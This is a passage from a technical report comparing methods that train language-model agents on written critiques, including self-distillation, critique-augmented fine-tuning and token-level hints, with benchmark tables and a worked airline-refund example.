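These comparisons don't show whether the content of the critique mattered, because a model could also benefit from having a second attempt. To test this, Song and colleagues repeated the training on Knights and Knaves and on math, but replaced each critique with "Your previous answer was correct" or "Your previous answer was incorrect." Self-distillation worked much less well with these sentences than with full critiques. This is one of the better comparisons between a bare rejection and a critique in training, because the reward and training method were the same in both versions, so the difference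 must come from the rest of the critique.

When the model trained on Knights and Knaves with ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts, its first-attempt accuracy was about the same with the sentence as with the critique. Song and colleagues explain that without self-distillation, neither kind of feedback had much influence on the first attempt. A precise critique is of little use if the training method does not carry its benefit over to situations without a critique.

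The test still doesn't isolate the effect of naming the fault, because the critiques often did more than name it. In one Shortest Path example, the model wrongly concludes that no route exists. The critique identifies the move the model overlooked, then lists every square on a route to the destination. In a math example, the critique identifies a mistake in addition and gives the correct sum, which is also the final answer. The model could have copied the route or the sum. The critic's instructions asked for concrete hints, and nobody tested critiques that named the fault without them.

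### What a higher score can miss

A higher score on the first attempt shows that the model makes fewer mistakes without help, but not that it learned to avoid the fault named in the critique, since the puzzles and math problems reward only the final answer. In one of the printed Knights and Knaves examples, the model first assumes that a character called Avery is honest, and the critique objects that this is circular and suggests testing the possibilities. In its revision, the model drops the assumption but doesn't test anything. It mentions that a truth table could help, never draws one, and gives an answer that happens to be right. Self-distillation would treat this as a successful revision and make the model more likely to write similar reasoning.

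Likewise, a refund agent that declines without looking up the fare rules would pass a test that checks only the database. To select revisions that correct this fault, the airline would also have to check that the agent looked up the rules.

The scores are even weaker evidence of whether the correction was narrow. Song and colleagues tested the models almost entirely on the kinds of tasks they had trained them on. The main exception was creative writing, where they trained the models on stories and also tested them on a wider range of writing, including business and legal documents. Self-distillation scored 6.71 out of 10 on this wider test, compared with 5.71 before training and 5.92 with reward alone. Training on stories therefore didn't make other writing worse on average, but performance on particular tasks may still have declined.

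In their larger study of summaries, Scheurer and colleagues directly measured how much training changed the model overall. They had the trained models write text without any prompt and compared how likely that text was under the original GPT-3. Training on revisions changed the model the most, although they had expected it to cause less change than training on human-written summaries, because a model had written the revisions. This conflicts with Chen and colleagues' explanation for their results with code, that learning from repairs requires smaller changes to the weights. The result is a reason to doubt that training on revisions leaves the rest of a model's behavior unchanged, but the measurement can't show whether the additional change was harmful or whether it affected anything other than summaries.

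*Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* describes DITTO, a related method that did reduce one side effect. DITTO trains a model to imitate people in conversations, role-play and similar tasks. It groups first attempts with revisions and compares each score with the group average. If two of eight first attempts and all eight revisions succeed, the average is 0.625, so training makes the successful answers more likely and the failed ones less likely. DITTO averaged 0.726 across ten tasks, compared with 0.678 for training with reward alone, though it did slightly worse on two of them.

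In one of these tasks, characters pursue private goals in conversation while keeping certain secrets. The model became worse at keeping secrets as training with reward alone continued, while DITTO preserved this ability better. This is rare evidence that written feedback can prevent damage that occurs when training with reward alone. However, the judge assessed secret-keeping, among other qualities, so the critiques could mention it. The result doesn't show what happens to behavior that no critique mentions.

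## Training on the words of the critique

Most of the training methods described so far use a critique to obtain a better attempt, then train the agent on that attempt alone. Developers can also keep the critique in the training text, in one of two places. The agent can learn to write the critique of its own mistake, as in the feedback modeling that Song and colleagues added to reinforcement learning. Or it can read some feedback first and learn to produce an answer that fits it. If $x$ is the task, $o$ an attempt and $c$ the critique, the options compare as follows:

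| Method | What the model reads | What it learns to write | What training increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The task | A good attempt | $\log \pi(o \mid x)$ |
| Critique prediction | The task and an attempt | The critique of that attempt | $\log \pi(c \mid x, o)$ |
| Feedback conditioning | The task and some feedback | The attempt that received it | $\log \pi(o \mid x, c)$ |

### Explaining a mistake, then correcting it

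Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, applied critique prediction to agents. Their method, Critique-Augmented Agentic Fine-Tuning (CAFT), has four steps:

1. The student model attempts each training task 16 times.
2. An expert model reviews every turn, whether a tool call or a message, and decides whether it was a mistake.
3. For each mistake, the expert writes what was wrong and the exact action that the student should have taken.
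4. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the student to write the critique and then the corrected action, with its mistake still in view.

In the customer-service tasks, the expert has access to the reference solution, the grading criteria and the simulated customer's hidden instructions, which the student does not. It writes each critique as one first-person sentence, as if the student were reflecting on its own action. It must also judge whether each turn affected the outcome, because without this requirement it tended to mark every step as a mistake.

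In the refund case, the expert would flag step 2, and the training example would look like this:

| Part of the example | Content | Does the student learn to write it? |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation so far | The company rules, the customer's request and the reservation record | No |
| The mistake | A call to the refund tool, sending $620 to the credit card | No |
| The flag | A message that a coach judged the last action to be a mistake, asking for an explanation and the correct action | No |
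| The critique | "I issued the refund without checking the fare rules for this ticket." | Yes |
| The corrected action | A call that looks up the fare rules | Yes |

Training on corrected actions alone would use only the first and last rows. In this example, the corrected action already partly reveals the fault. If the agent had looked up the rules and refunded the ticket anyway, the corrected action would be a refusal, and only the critique would contain the reason for it.

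Let $h_t$ be everything the student has read before turn $t$, $a_t$ its action, $\rho$ the flag, $c_t$ the critique and $\tilde{a}_t$ the corrected action. Each training example consists of a text to read, $q_t$, and a text to write, $y_t$:

$$(q_t, y_t) = \begin{cases}(h_t,\; a_t) & \text{if the action was correct}\\ (h_t\, a_t\, \rho,\;\; c_t\, \tilde{a}_t) & \text{if it was a mistake}\end{cases}$$

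The student therefore also practices actions that the expert approved, but these count only a tenth as much in training. The flag and the critiques are used only during training. In the test, the agent receives no feedback and does not critique itself, so any benefit has to appear in the actions it chooses.

### Critiques compared with corrected actions

Zeng and colleagues tested the method on 60 held-out airline and retail tasks from τ²-Bench and 100 requests in the simulated shop WebShop, with 16 attempts at each. They trained four students, with Gemma 4 31B as the expert for all four. Within each row of the table, the trajectories and expert annotations are the same, and only the treatment of flagged turns differs. The figures are success rates in percent.

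| Student and environment | Untrained | Corrected action, mistake removed | Corrected action, mistake in view | Critique only | Critique and corrected action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B, τ²-Bench | 24.5 | 35.9 | 37.0 | 42.6 | 46.6 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, τ²-Bench | 42.4 | 49.7 | 49.3 | 53.2 | 52.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B, τ²-Bench | 65.1 | 66.7 | 67.0 | 69.4 | 69.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, τ²-Bench | 47.8 | 52.1 | 57.6 | 59.3 | 60.3 |
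| Gemma 4 E2B, WebShop | 43.1 | 54.6 | 55.9 | 60.3 | 65.3 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, WebShop | 42.1 | 59.2 | 58.0 | 59.5 | 62.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, WebShop | 53.1 | 59.6 | 57.9 | 60.4 | 61.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, WebShop | 24.3 | 31.6 | 37.1 | 54.8 | 58.9 |

The full method beat ordinary training on corrected actions in all eight rows, by 8.4 points on average. Critiques alone also beat corrected actions alone in all eight, by an average of 5.0 points when both kept the mistake in view. Without the row for Nemotron on WebShop, these average advantages fall to 5.6 and 3.1 points. Keeping the mistake in view without a critique added only 1.3 points on average and lowered the score in three rows.

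The critique-only students improved without ever practicing the right action at the turns where they had gone wrong. But a critique can reveal the right action without stating it. For example, "I issued the refund without checking the fare rules" leaves little doubt that the agent should check the rules first. The experiment also has no group that learned from a bare rejection. It tests something harder to show, which is whether naming the fault still helps once the agent has seen the right action, and in these tests it did.

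To check whether the students were making fewer mistakes, Zeng and colleagues let the expert correct three of the students during the test and counted its corrections. After training, corrections fell from 4.19 to 3.20 per customer-service conversation for Gemma 4 E2B, and from 5.99 to 2.66 per WebShop attempt for Nemotron. But with the expert helping, the trained shoppers succeeded less often than the untrained ones, 68% to 75% of the time compared with 80% or 81%. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the errors the expert missed had become more damaging. They did not sort the corrections by type of fault, so we can't tell whether each critique removed the particular fault it named.

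The approved actions were important for preserving the rest of the agent's behavior. When Zeng and colleagues left them out of Nemotron's training, its success on τ²-Bench fell from 60.3% to 53.2%. They attribute this to worse performance on ordinary turns, which make up most of a trajectory. Giving the approved actions half the weight of the mistakes was also harmful, apparently because the student then spent too much of its training imitating itself.

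### What the expert has to know

The expert's access to the answer mattered more than its instructions. Zeng and colleagues hid the reference solution and the other privileged information from the expert but still let it read the company rules and the conversation. The three smaller students' success on τ²-Bench fell by an average of 7.5 points, ranging from 2.6 for Nemotron to 12.4 for Gemma 4 E2B. Both small Gemma students did worse with critiques and corrections from the uninformed expert than with corrected actions alone from the informed one.

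Replacing the detailed instructions about which mistakes to look for with two simple questions did less harm, as long as the expert could see the answer. Gemma 4 E2B's score fell 6.5 points, Gemma 4 E4B's fell 2.1, and Nemotron's rose slightly.

In the rows for Gemma 4 31B, the model was both student and expert, critiquing itself while able to see the answer. Its success rose by 4.3 points on τ²-Bench and 7.9 on WebShop. The advantage over corrected actions was small, at 2.7 and 1.4 points, but it shows that the critic doesn't have to be a stronger model, provided it knows something the agent didn't know when it acted. An airline could supply that knowledge by having employees record the correct outcome of each training conversation.

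### Copying an expert's trajectories

If a stronger model is available, the simplest approach is to train the student on the stronger model's successful trajectories. On τ²-Bench, this worked slightly better than CAFT for the two small Gemma students, at 50.4% and 53.8%, but worse for Nemotron, at 53.3%. Mixing the two kinds of training equally raised the Gemma students to 53.7% and 60.1%, while Nemotron did best with CAFT alone.

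In WebShop, the three students did worse after being trained to copy the expert. They succeeded on 15% to 19% of their attempts, while the expert succeeded on 53.1%. They kept searching for products until they ran out of turns, without buying one. Zeng and colleagues think the students had learned how the expert explores but not when it stops. A critique of the student's own trajectory can address a fault like this directly, whereas an expert that never makes the mistake doesn't show how to avoid it.

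In a single case study, CAFT also gave Nemotron a better starting point for reinforcement learning. After the same reinforcement learning on τ²-Bench, the CAFT version finished about five points ahead of versions that started from the untrained model or from a model trained to copy an expert's trajectories. The version that had copied the expert earned more reward during reinforcement learning than the one that started untrained, but did no better on new tasks. A second round of CAFT helped all four students in WebShop but lowered Gemma 4 31B's success on τ²-Bench from 69.4% to 65.4%.

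### Critique Fine-Tuning

CAFT extends an idea that Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) tried on single answers to questions in *Critique Fine-Tuning*. They took 50,000 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, with answers of mixed quality. GPT-4o wrote a critique of every answer and judged about 56% of the answers correct. The student model was trained only to write these critiques, then tested on answering questions.

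Training on critiques produced a higher average score across six mathematics benchmarks than the best of three forms of imitation, for each of three models with about 7 billion parameters. One form of imitation trained the student on GPT-4o's own answers.

| Model | Untrained | Best imitation | Critique Fine-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3 | 24.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4 | 38.2 | 48.6 |
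| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 50.4 | 57.1 |

Training worked even though some of the critiques were flawed. Wang and colleagues checked 50 and found problems in about 20%, such as missed errors or objections to correct steps. With critiques from the weaker GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score fell to 52.0, still higher than with imitation training. However, the trained models did worse on the test when they critiqued and revised their own answers than when they answered directly.

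Researchers disagree about the side effects. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B became better at following instructions, with its score on the IFEval benchmark rising from 26.6% to 33.5%. Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, report that the same kind of training reduced Llama-3.1-8B Instruct's score from 76.9% to 55.6%. The two results may be compatible, because Wang and colleagues started with a model that was already poor at following instructions, so its score had less room to fall. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues, who were proposing a rival method, attribute the drop to training the model only to write critiques, which may make it drift towards that format when it should be answering. CAFT's approved actions probably help to prevent this.

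### Could longer training targets explain the gain?

A critique followed by a corrected action is longer than the action alone, so the student has more words to learn from. Zeng and colleagues did not test whether other text of the same length would have helped as much, and they did not shuffle the critiques to pair them with the wrong mistakes. Most of the evidence on this question comes from other tasks.

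Wang and colleagues repeated their training with critiques about as long as the solutions used for imitation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 55.2 with these critiques, 57.1 with critiques of any length, and 50.4 with the best imitation training. Length can therefore explain only a small part of the gain over imitation.

*Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2024) examined the effect of extra text more closely. The researchers trained small models to answer multiple-choice questions and then write an explanation. Because the answer came first, the explanation could not help the model find the answer during the test, yet GPT-2's accuracy on one set of questions rose from 63.1% to 70.9%. When they put meaningless filler before the answer instead, accuracy rose somewhat but never reached the level achieved with explanations.

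However, they also found that scrambling the words of the explanation reduced GPT-2's accuracy only to 69.6%, and that a few well-chosen words worked as well as the whole explanation. The content mattered, but it didn't need to form a coherent argument. If critiques work the same way, much of the benefit in the refund example could come from the words "fare rules" appearing near a refund call in the training text.

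Kapusuzoglu and colleagues varied only the content of the critique and found that critiques of the wrong problem worked worse than one generic sentence. In their method, the student reads its own answer and a critique, then learns to write a stronger model's revision. In the test, it sees only the question. On 40 competition problems, students trained with the right critiques scored 31.7%, those trained with the generic sentence scored 26.7%, and those trained with critiques of other problems scored 18.3%. The order was the same on a larger set of 500 problems, but the scores were much closer, at 55.5%, 54.0% and 53.3%.

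Longer critiques aren't necessarily better. In *Critique-GRPO*, which trains a model on revisions as well as rewards, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 41.2% across eight benchmarks with rewards alone. Adding revisions made after a seven-token verdict raised the average to 44.6%, and using critiques of about 683 tokens instead raised it to 47.1%. With critiques about three times as long, it was 46.0%. More than half of the 5.9-point gain came with the verdict alone, so the chance to revise helped as well as the explanation.

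Together, these results make it unlikely that length alone explains CAFT's advantage. For agents, the closest test of whether a critique's content matters is the one with the uninformed expert, whose critiques had the same format but worked less well. However, hiding the answer from the expert could also have changed which turns it flagged and which corrections it proposed. Swapping critiques between different mistakes made by the same kind of agent would be a cleaner test.

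### Why predicting a fault might change the next action

The same weights produce both the critique and the action. To predict "I issued the refund without checking the fare rules," the model has to distinguish conversations in which it checked the rules from those in which it didn't. Training can strengthen its internal representation of that difference, which it can then use when choosing an action. A corrected action also depends on whether the model checked the rules, but the model may be able to predict that action from something else, such as the price.

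The experiments by Lampinen and colleagues support this account. Their agents learned to predict explanations much faster than they learned the tasks, as one would expect if the explanations were teaching them what to attend to. The researchers also trained agents to reconstruct the images they saw. An image supplies far more information than a sentence, but reconstruction was a poor substitute for explanations because most of the detail in an image has nothing to do with which choice is right.

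The critiques may work simply because they contain useful facts. An expert that has seen the reference solutions may include the company rules, or what the benchmark rewards, in its critiques. The student could learn these facts as it would from a manual, and they would help on new tasks from the same benchmark. Researchers could test this by training another student on the same facts without attaching them to its mistakes. Zeng and colleagues leave open why critiques work as training targets.

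### Producing answers that fit the feedback

Feedback conditioning reverses the order of attempt and feedback, so the model reads the feedback first and learns to write the attempt. Tayal and colleagues trace this method to work from 2024 that began keeping the critique in the training text. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a version that needs neither a revision nor a reward.

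Their model answered mathematics and general reasoning questions, and GPT-5-nano commented on the answers. They then put each comment *before* its question and trained the model to reproduce the answer that had received it. Bad answers stayed in the training data, labeled by the comments that described them. In the test, the researchers asked for a good answer by putting favorable feedback, such as "Correct and clear," before the question. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $p(c \mid x, o)$ is the chance that the critic gives feedback $c$ to answer $o$, the ideal result of this training is

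$$\pi(o \mid x, c) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, o)$$

The model keeps its original tendencies but favors answers that would have earned the requested feedback. In a second stage, it answers new questions conditioned on favorable feedback, receives new comments, and trains on those comments.

The model learned to follow the feedback closely. On 500 mathematics problems, it scored 68.5% after favorable feedback and 17.1% after feedback calling the answer incoherent and incomplete. Its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 27.0% to 28.8% after the first stage and to 38.7% after the second. Training with GRPO on numerical scores from the same critic reached 38.4%. In the second stage, when the researchers asked the model for answers that would earn praise for being concise, the answers kept getting shorter and training became unstable, so the researchers removed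 such comments.

This method matched training on scores, but it wasn't a test of whether naming a fault helps. GPT-5-nano was instructed not to mention where an answer went wrong or how to improve it, so a typical comment might call the reasoning unclear or incomplete. For the refund, the equivalent would be "incorrect and careless, though polite," which rules out none of the four suspicions. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) also points out that such methods treat feedback as a goal and do not use it to work out which part of a failed attempt was to blame. Even if a comment mentioned the fare rules, the model would learn to skip them when that comment appeared, and would still have to infer what to do when asked for a good result.

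In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) extended feedback conditioning to much earlier stages of training. They put a short critique before each training document and found that this beat other forms of feedback, such as a quality label, by 2.6 points on average. The critiques rate a document's style, accuracy and usefulness, so they help a model tell good text from bad but don't correct the model's own actions.

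Luo and colleagues also tried Critique Fine-Tuning on their vague comments. The model's average on the five mathematics benchmarks fell from 27.0% to 9.1%, although detailed critiques had improved the same base model in Wang and colleagues' tests. Training a model to write critiques therefore seems to depend on the critiques containing useful information. Developers who have only casual remarks from users may do better to put them before the answer. When Luo and colleagues did this with simulated user comments such as "I am confused," the model averaged 32.8%, only 2.5 points less than with comments in the style of a professional reviewer.

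## Training on a written hint at the step that failed

Training on a whole revision makes every word of the new attempt more likely, including words that had nothing to do with the fault. Developers can instead keep the failed attempt and use a critique to work out which of its words to change. This is the form of self-distillation that gives feedback token by token, with the critique in the teacher's prompt. For the refund agent, it would work like this:

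1. The agent attempts the task, and a critic picks out step 2, the call to the refund tool, as the faulty message.
2. The critic writes a short hint, such as "Look up the fare rules before you issue a refund."
3. The developers insert the hint just before the faulty message and run the model over that message again. The model writes nothing new. At each token of the old message, the developers record the probability it gives to every possible next token.
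4. They record the same probabilities without the hint.
5. They adjust the weights so that the probabilities without the hint move towards those with it.

Let $h$ be everything the agent had read before the faulty message, $c$ the hint, and $a_1, \ldots, a_n$ the tokens of the message. Training reduces

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h, a_{<i}) \,\big\|\, \pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid h, c, a_{<i})\big)$$

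where $a_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before the $i$-th. The student is $\pi_\theta$, and the teacher is $\pi_{\bar\theta}$, whose probabilities stay fixed during the update. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \ln \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

It is zero when they are identical. Suppose the refund agent has three tools at step 2 and each tool's name is a single token. The probabilities are made up.

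| Tool | Without the hint ($p$) | With the hint ($q$) | $\ln(q/p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a refund | 80% | 10% | −2.08 |
| Look up the fare rules | 15% | 85% | +1.73 |
| Transfer to an employee | 5% | 5% | 0 |

The divergence is 0.80 × 2.08 − 0.15 × 1.73 + 0, or about 1.40. If training reduced it to zero, the agent would look up the fare rules 85% of the time without a hint. Training can favor the right tool even though the agent never looked up the rules in this attempt, because the teacher gives a probability to each of the three tools. A reward of zero would only make the refund call less likely, without indicating which tool should replace it.

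The rest of the message includes the $620 and the credit card. The hint doesn't concern either, so the teacher's probabilities for those tokens should stay about the same, and training should not change how the model writes them. A hint could therefore produce a narrow change, provided that the model understands it.

### The missing tool in Composer 2.5

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes using this method to train a commercial coding agent. The agent's trajectories can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. In Cursor's example, the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets the error "Tool not found", and continues with valid calls. One bad call among hundreds hardly affects the final reward, so ordinary reinforcement learning does little to discourage it.

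Cursor inserts a hint at that turn, beginning "Reminder: Available tools…" and listing the tools. With the hint in its context, the model gives a lower probability to the unavailable tool and a higher one to a valid replacement. Cursor then removes the hint and trains the model towards those probabilities. This training applies only to that turn, while ordinary reinforcement learning continues on the whole trajectory. Cursor used the same method on other behavior, including coding style and how the agent communicates with users.

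The reminder gives the agent the information it needed to avoid the fault but doesn't state the fault, so the model has to work out the rest. An update limited to one turn can still affect behavior on other turns, so a separate test is needed to check whether such a correction stays within its scope.

The announcement doesn't include a comparison that isolates the effect of the hints. Cursor also trained Composer 2.5 on harder problems and on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it used for the predecessor, so we can't tell from the model's overall improvement how much the hints contributed.

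### Test results compared with rewards

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, published in January 2026, had already compared this kind of training with reward-only training on programming problems. The teacher's extra text could include error messages, failed tests, and a correct program if the model had written one in another attempt at the same problem. This text came before the whole answer, so the researchers did not have to choose a faulty step.

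One of their examples shows how the teacher can find the fault on its own. Qwen3-8B had to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to *n*, and its answer included *n*. After the feedback "Don't include n", the teacher's predictions matched nearly all of the original answer and differed mainly at the few tokens that set the end of the range.

On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 competition problems, self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's score from 27.9% to 48.8%. GRPO, which trains on rewards alone, reached 41.2%, and three other reward-only methods did no better. Self-distillation matched GRPO's final score after a quarter as many attempts. The model apparently trained on the same problems it was finally tested on, with half of the final checks hidden during training, so these scores may not carry over to new problems.

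The researchers tested whether self-distillation beat GRPO because its feedback contained more information than a reward or because each token received its own correction. They averaged all the corrections in an attempt into one number, like the one GRPO uses. This version still clearly beat GRPO, so the additional information helped by itself. Correcting tokens individually helped further, especially when the corrections covered the 100 most likely tokens at each position instead of only the top one.

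Some of that information wasn't about faults, though. The researchers also varied the information they gave the teacher. The table shows the teacher's accuracy when it wrote new answers before training, how often those answers produced the same test output as the failed attempt, and the student's accuracy after a slightly shorter training run.

| What the teacher saw | Teacher's accuracy | Same output as before | Student's accuracy |
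|---|---|---|---|
| Test output | 32.5% | 13.7% | 39.9% |
| A correct program | 42.4% | 12.1% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 10.1% | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the failed attempt | 39.3% | 30.0% | 44.5% |

With test output alone, the student scored 39.9%, about the same as with reward-only training. The large gain also required correct programs, which a pass-or-fail test can identify. On science questions and tool use, the same method reached 70.2% using only the model's own correct answers and no written feedback, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. The 7.6-point advantage in programming therefore does not measure what naming the fault adds.

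Repeating the failed attempt in the teacher's prompt did harm, as the last row of the table shows. The teacher became three times as likely to produce the same test output, and the student's score fell by almost four points while its answers became less varied. This fits Gumaan's finding that models copy failed calls from their context, though Gumaan tested much smaller models.

The method was only slightly better than GRPO with the smallest Qwen3 models, and worse with Qwen2.5-1.5B. This is probably because small models can't make good use of the feedback, so their probabilities as teachers are a poor guide. Combining the two methods, with 90% of the weight on GRPO, helped Qwen3-0.6B but slightly reduced the score of Qwen3-8B.

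Developers must also choose which version of the model acts as the teacher. When the teacher used the student's latest weights, training eventually broke down, and the best score was 36.1%. A teacher that kept its original weights led to a score of 48.8%, and teachers that changed slowly led to slightly higher scores.

But the teacher doesn't have to be able to solve the problem. The researchers ran self-distillation separately on each of nine very hard problems, allowing 2,750 attempts. Self-distillation found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated independent attempts and 35.6% when the model kept the feedback in its context. At the start, the model almost never solved these problems, even with feedback in its context. Small corrections to its failed attempts were apparently enough to move it towards a solution.

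### Putting the hint at the right step

Most of the decisions in an agent's trajectory may be fine. In *HINT-SD*, Yeo, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested whether training only on the faulty decisions helps. Their agent, Qwen3-4B, read each of its failed trajectories and picked up to three steps that had contributed to the failure. For each step, it wrote what was wrong and what it should have done. The table gives average success rates on BFCL v3, which tests tool calls over several turns, and AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps.

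| Training | BFCL v3 | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 6.0% |
| Reward only (GRPO) | 31.6% | 7.5% |
| Feedback applied to the whole failed trajectory | 30.8% | 9.7% |
| Hints at every turn (OpenClaw-RL) | 28.3% | 7.7% |
| A hint at the first faulty step | 36.3% | 16.5% |
| Hints at up to three faulty steps | 41.9% | 18.5% |

Written feedback had a large advantage over rewards when it applied to the chosen steps, but little or none when it applied to the whole trajectory. One reason may be that the steps after the fault result from it. A teacher given the hint that the agent should have checked the fare rules can give little useful guidance on wording the later message that confirms the refund. The OpenClaw-RL row is a less direct comparison, because that method also uses rewards and bases each hint only on what happened right after the action.

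A hint's position also matters when an agent only reads it. On BFCL v3, the same feedback raised the success rate by 8.7 points when Yeo and colleagues inserted it just before the faulty action, but by only 2.7 points when they put it at the start of a new attempt.

The agent was fairly good at finding its own faults when they caused an error message. GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model, independently chose the same step as the agent for 85.4% of these faults, but for only 57.4% of faults in reasoning or in keeping track of the task. Failing to check the fare rules belongs to the harder group because the refund went through without an error. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote the feedback, the trained agent's success on BFCL v3 rose to 48.6%.

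### What the hint should contain

In *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the training method the same and changed the teacher's text, which allows a direct comparison between a bare verdict and a diagnosis of the fault. They trained Qwen3-4B on WebShop and τ-bench's retail tasks, and used τ-bench's airline tasks only for testing. After each attempt, the model read the whole trajectory and wrote a short diagnosis of each turn, sometimes with a corrected action.

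| What the teacher saw | Retail | Airline | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 27.2% | 12.0% | 21.8% |
| Whether the attempt succeeded | 28.2% | 13.0% | 33.9% |
| The tool's reply | 30.4% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| The diagnosis | 33.9% | 18.5% | 63.1% |
| All three | 34.9% | 19.6% | 68.8% |
| A successful demonstration | 22.5% | 8.5% | 17.4% |

Training with the diagnosis scored higher than training with the bare verdict, by 5.7 points on retail tasks, 5.5 on airline tasks and 29.2 in WebShop. This is some of the best evidence in the report that naming the fault improves training, because the rest of the method was the same. However, a diagnosis could include a corrected action, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of naming the fault from the effect of supplying the fix. Most of the results also come from a single training run.

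Liu and colleagues also measured which of the agent's words the teacher disagreed with. In one case, the agent made up a customer's name, searched for it, and got the reply "user not found". When the teacher had only this reply, the disagreement was mostly over the name. When it also had a diagnosis, the disagreement was over the choice of tool that caused the error, because the agent should have asked the customer. Naming the fault also directed more of the correction at the choice of tool across all turns where the agent chose the wrong one. The tool's name accounted for 2.2% of the disagreement when the teacher had only the reply and 37.6% when it also had the diagnosis.

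The full method also slightly outperformed GRPO, which scored 33.2%, 17.8% and 65.0%, while using one attempt per task instead of eight. It outperformed GRPO even though an annotator judged only 58.6% of a sample of the diagnoses fully correct.

The demonstration contained a complete solution, but it made the agent worse than before training. Liu and colleagues think the teacher favored actions that matched the demonstration even when they didn't suit the student's situation. For example, if a demonstration starts with an order lookup, a teacher may favor that action before the student has asked who the customer is.

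Short hints can also beat full solutions in mathematics, though by less. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher either a worked solution or a brief description, such as the name of a useful method. Students with 4 and 8 billion parameters scored 1.4 and 1.6 points higher with the best descriptions than with the full solution, but a student with 1.7 billion did slightly better with the full solution. The full solution changed the teacher's probabilities the most for all three sizes, so a hint that causes a larger change is not necessarily better.

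A student can even improve for reasons unrelated to the hidden text. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) compared math teachers that saw a worked solution with teachers that saw only the problem. At 4 billion parameters, students of the teacher that saw only the problem scored 15.2 points higher. Most of the benefit came from the teacher's reasoning mode, which was switched off in the student. Even the teachers that saw the solution recognized only 13% to 25.5% of faulty partial answers as faulty. These findings don't contradict the agent results, because a worked solution isn't a critique. But they show why a study of hints needs a comparison with an otherwise identical teacher that gets no hint or only a verdict.

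### Scores on unrelated tasks

Few studies of written feedback check what else changed in the model. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* did, by testing Qwen3-8B on four unrelated benchmarks after the programming training. These were IFEval, MMLU-Pro (a test of general knowledge and reasoning), and two parts of ArenaHard (difficult requests and creative writing), in which a model judges the answers.

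| Training | Programming | IFEval | Difficult requests | Creative writing | MMLU-Pro | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 | 43.5 |
| Self-distillation | 48.8 | 83.2 | 12.3 | 11.1 | 62.9 | 42.4 |
| Reward only (GRPO) | 41.2 | 82.2 | 12.0 | 10.8 | 62.3 | 41.8 |
| Fine-tuning on revisions | 42.7 | 83.7 | 11.2 | 8.9 | 61.9 | 41.4 |

Self-distillation produced the largest gain in programming and the smallest drop in the average score on unrelated tasks, at 1.1 points. That drop was only 0.6 points smaller than with reward-only training and 1.0 smaller than with fine-tuning. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and the researchers give no margins of error for them. The clearest difference is in creative writing, where scores fell by 4.8 points after fine-tuning on revisions and by 2.6 after self-distillation.

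Liu and colleagues found even smaller changes after training on retail tasks. The agent's score on MMLU, an easier relative of MMLU-Pro, went from 59.60 to 59.54 with written diagnoses and to 59.61 with rewards alone. These results suggest that hints do little general damage, but they are weak evidence that hints change only the faulty behavior, since an agent that had started refusing every refund could still do well on a general knowledge test.

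### Why a better teacher may not produce a better student

This kind of training assumes that a student will improve by moving towards a better teacher. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) proves that this isn't always true, using a choice between an excellent action, a mediocre one and a bad one, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The refund agent's three tools can illustrate the problem, again with made-up probabilities. The last two columns show the result of one small, idealized training step with the usual loss and with the loss the paper proposes.

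| Tool | Reward | Student | Teacher | Usual loss | Proposed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the fare rules | 1 | 10% | 70% | 14.8% | 16.0% |
| Transfer to an employee | 0.5 | 60% | 1% | 48.7% | 54.1% |
| Issue a refund | 0 | 30% | 29% | 36.5% | 29.9% |
| Average reward | | 0.400 | 0.705 | 0.392 | 0.431 |

The teacher is much better than the student, yet the usual training step lowers the student's reward. The student transfers customers 60 times as often as the teacher, so training sharply lowers the probability of a transfer. The other probabilities rise to compensate, and the faulty refund gets a large share of the increase, even though its probability is slightly lower under the teacher than under the student.

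In this example, the student would eventually match the teacher if it kept training on the same case and the teacher didn't change, because the loss is zero only when the two match. Developers can't count on that in real training, which moves on to new attempts and hints and may also change the teacher.

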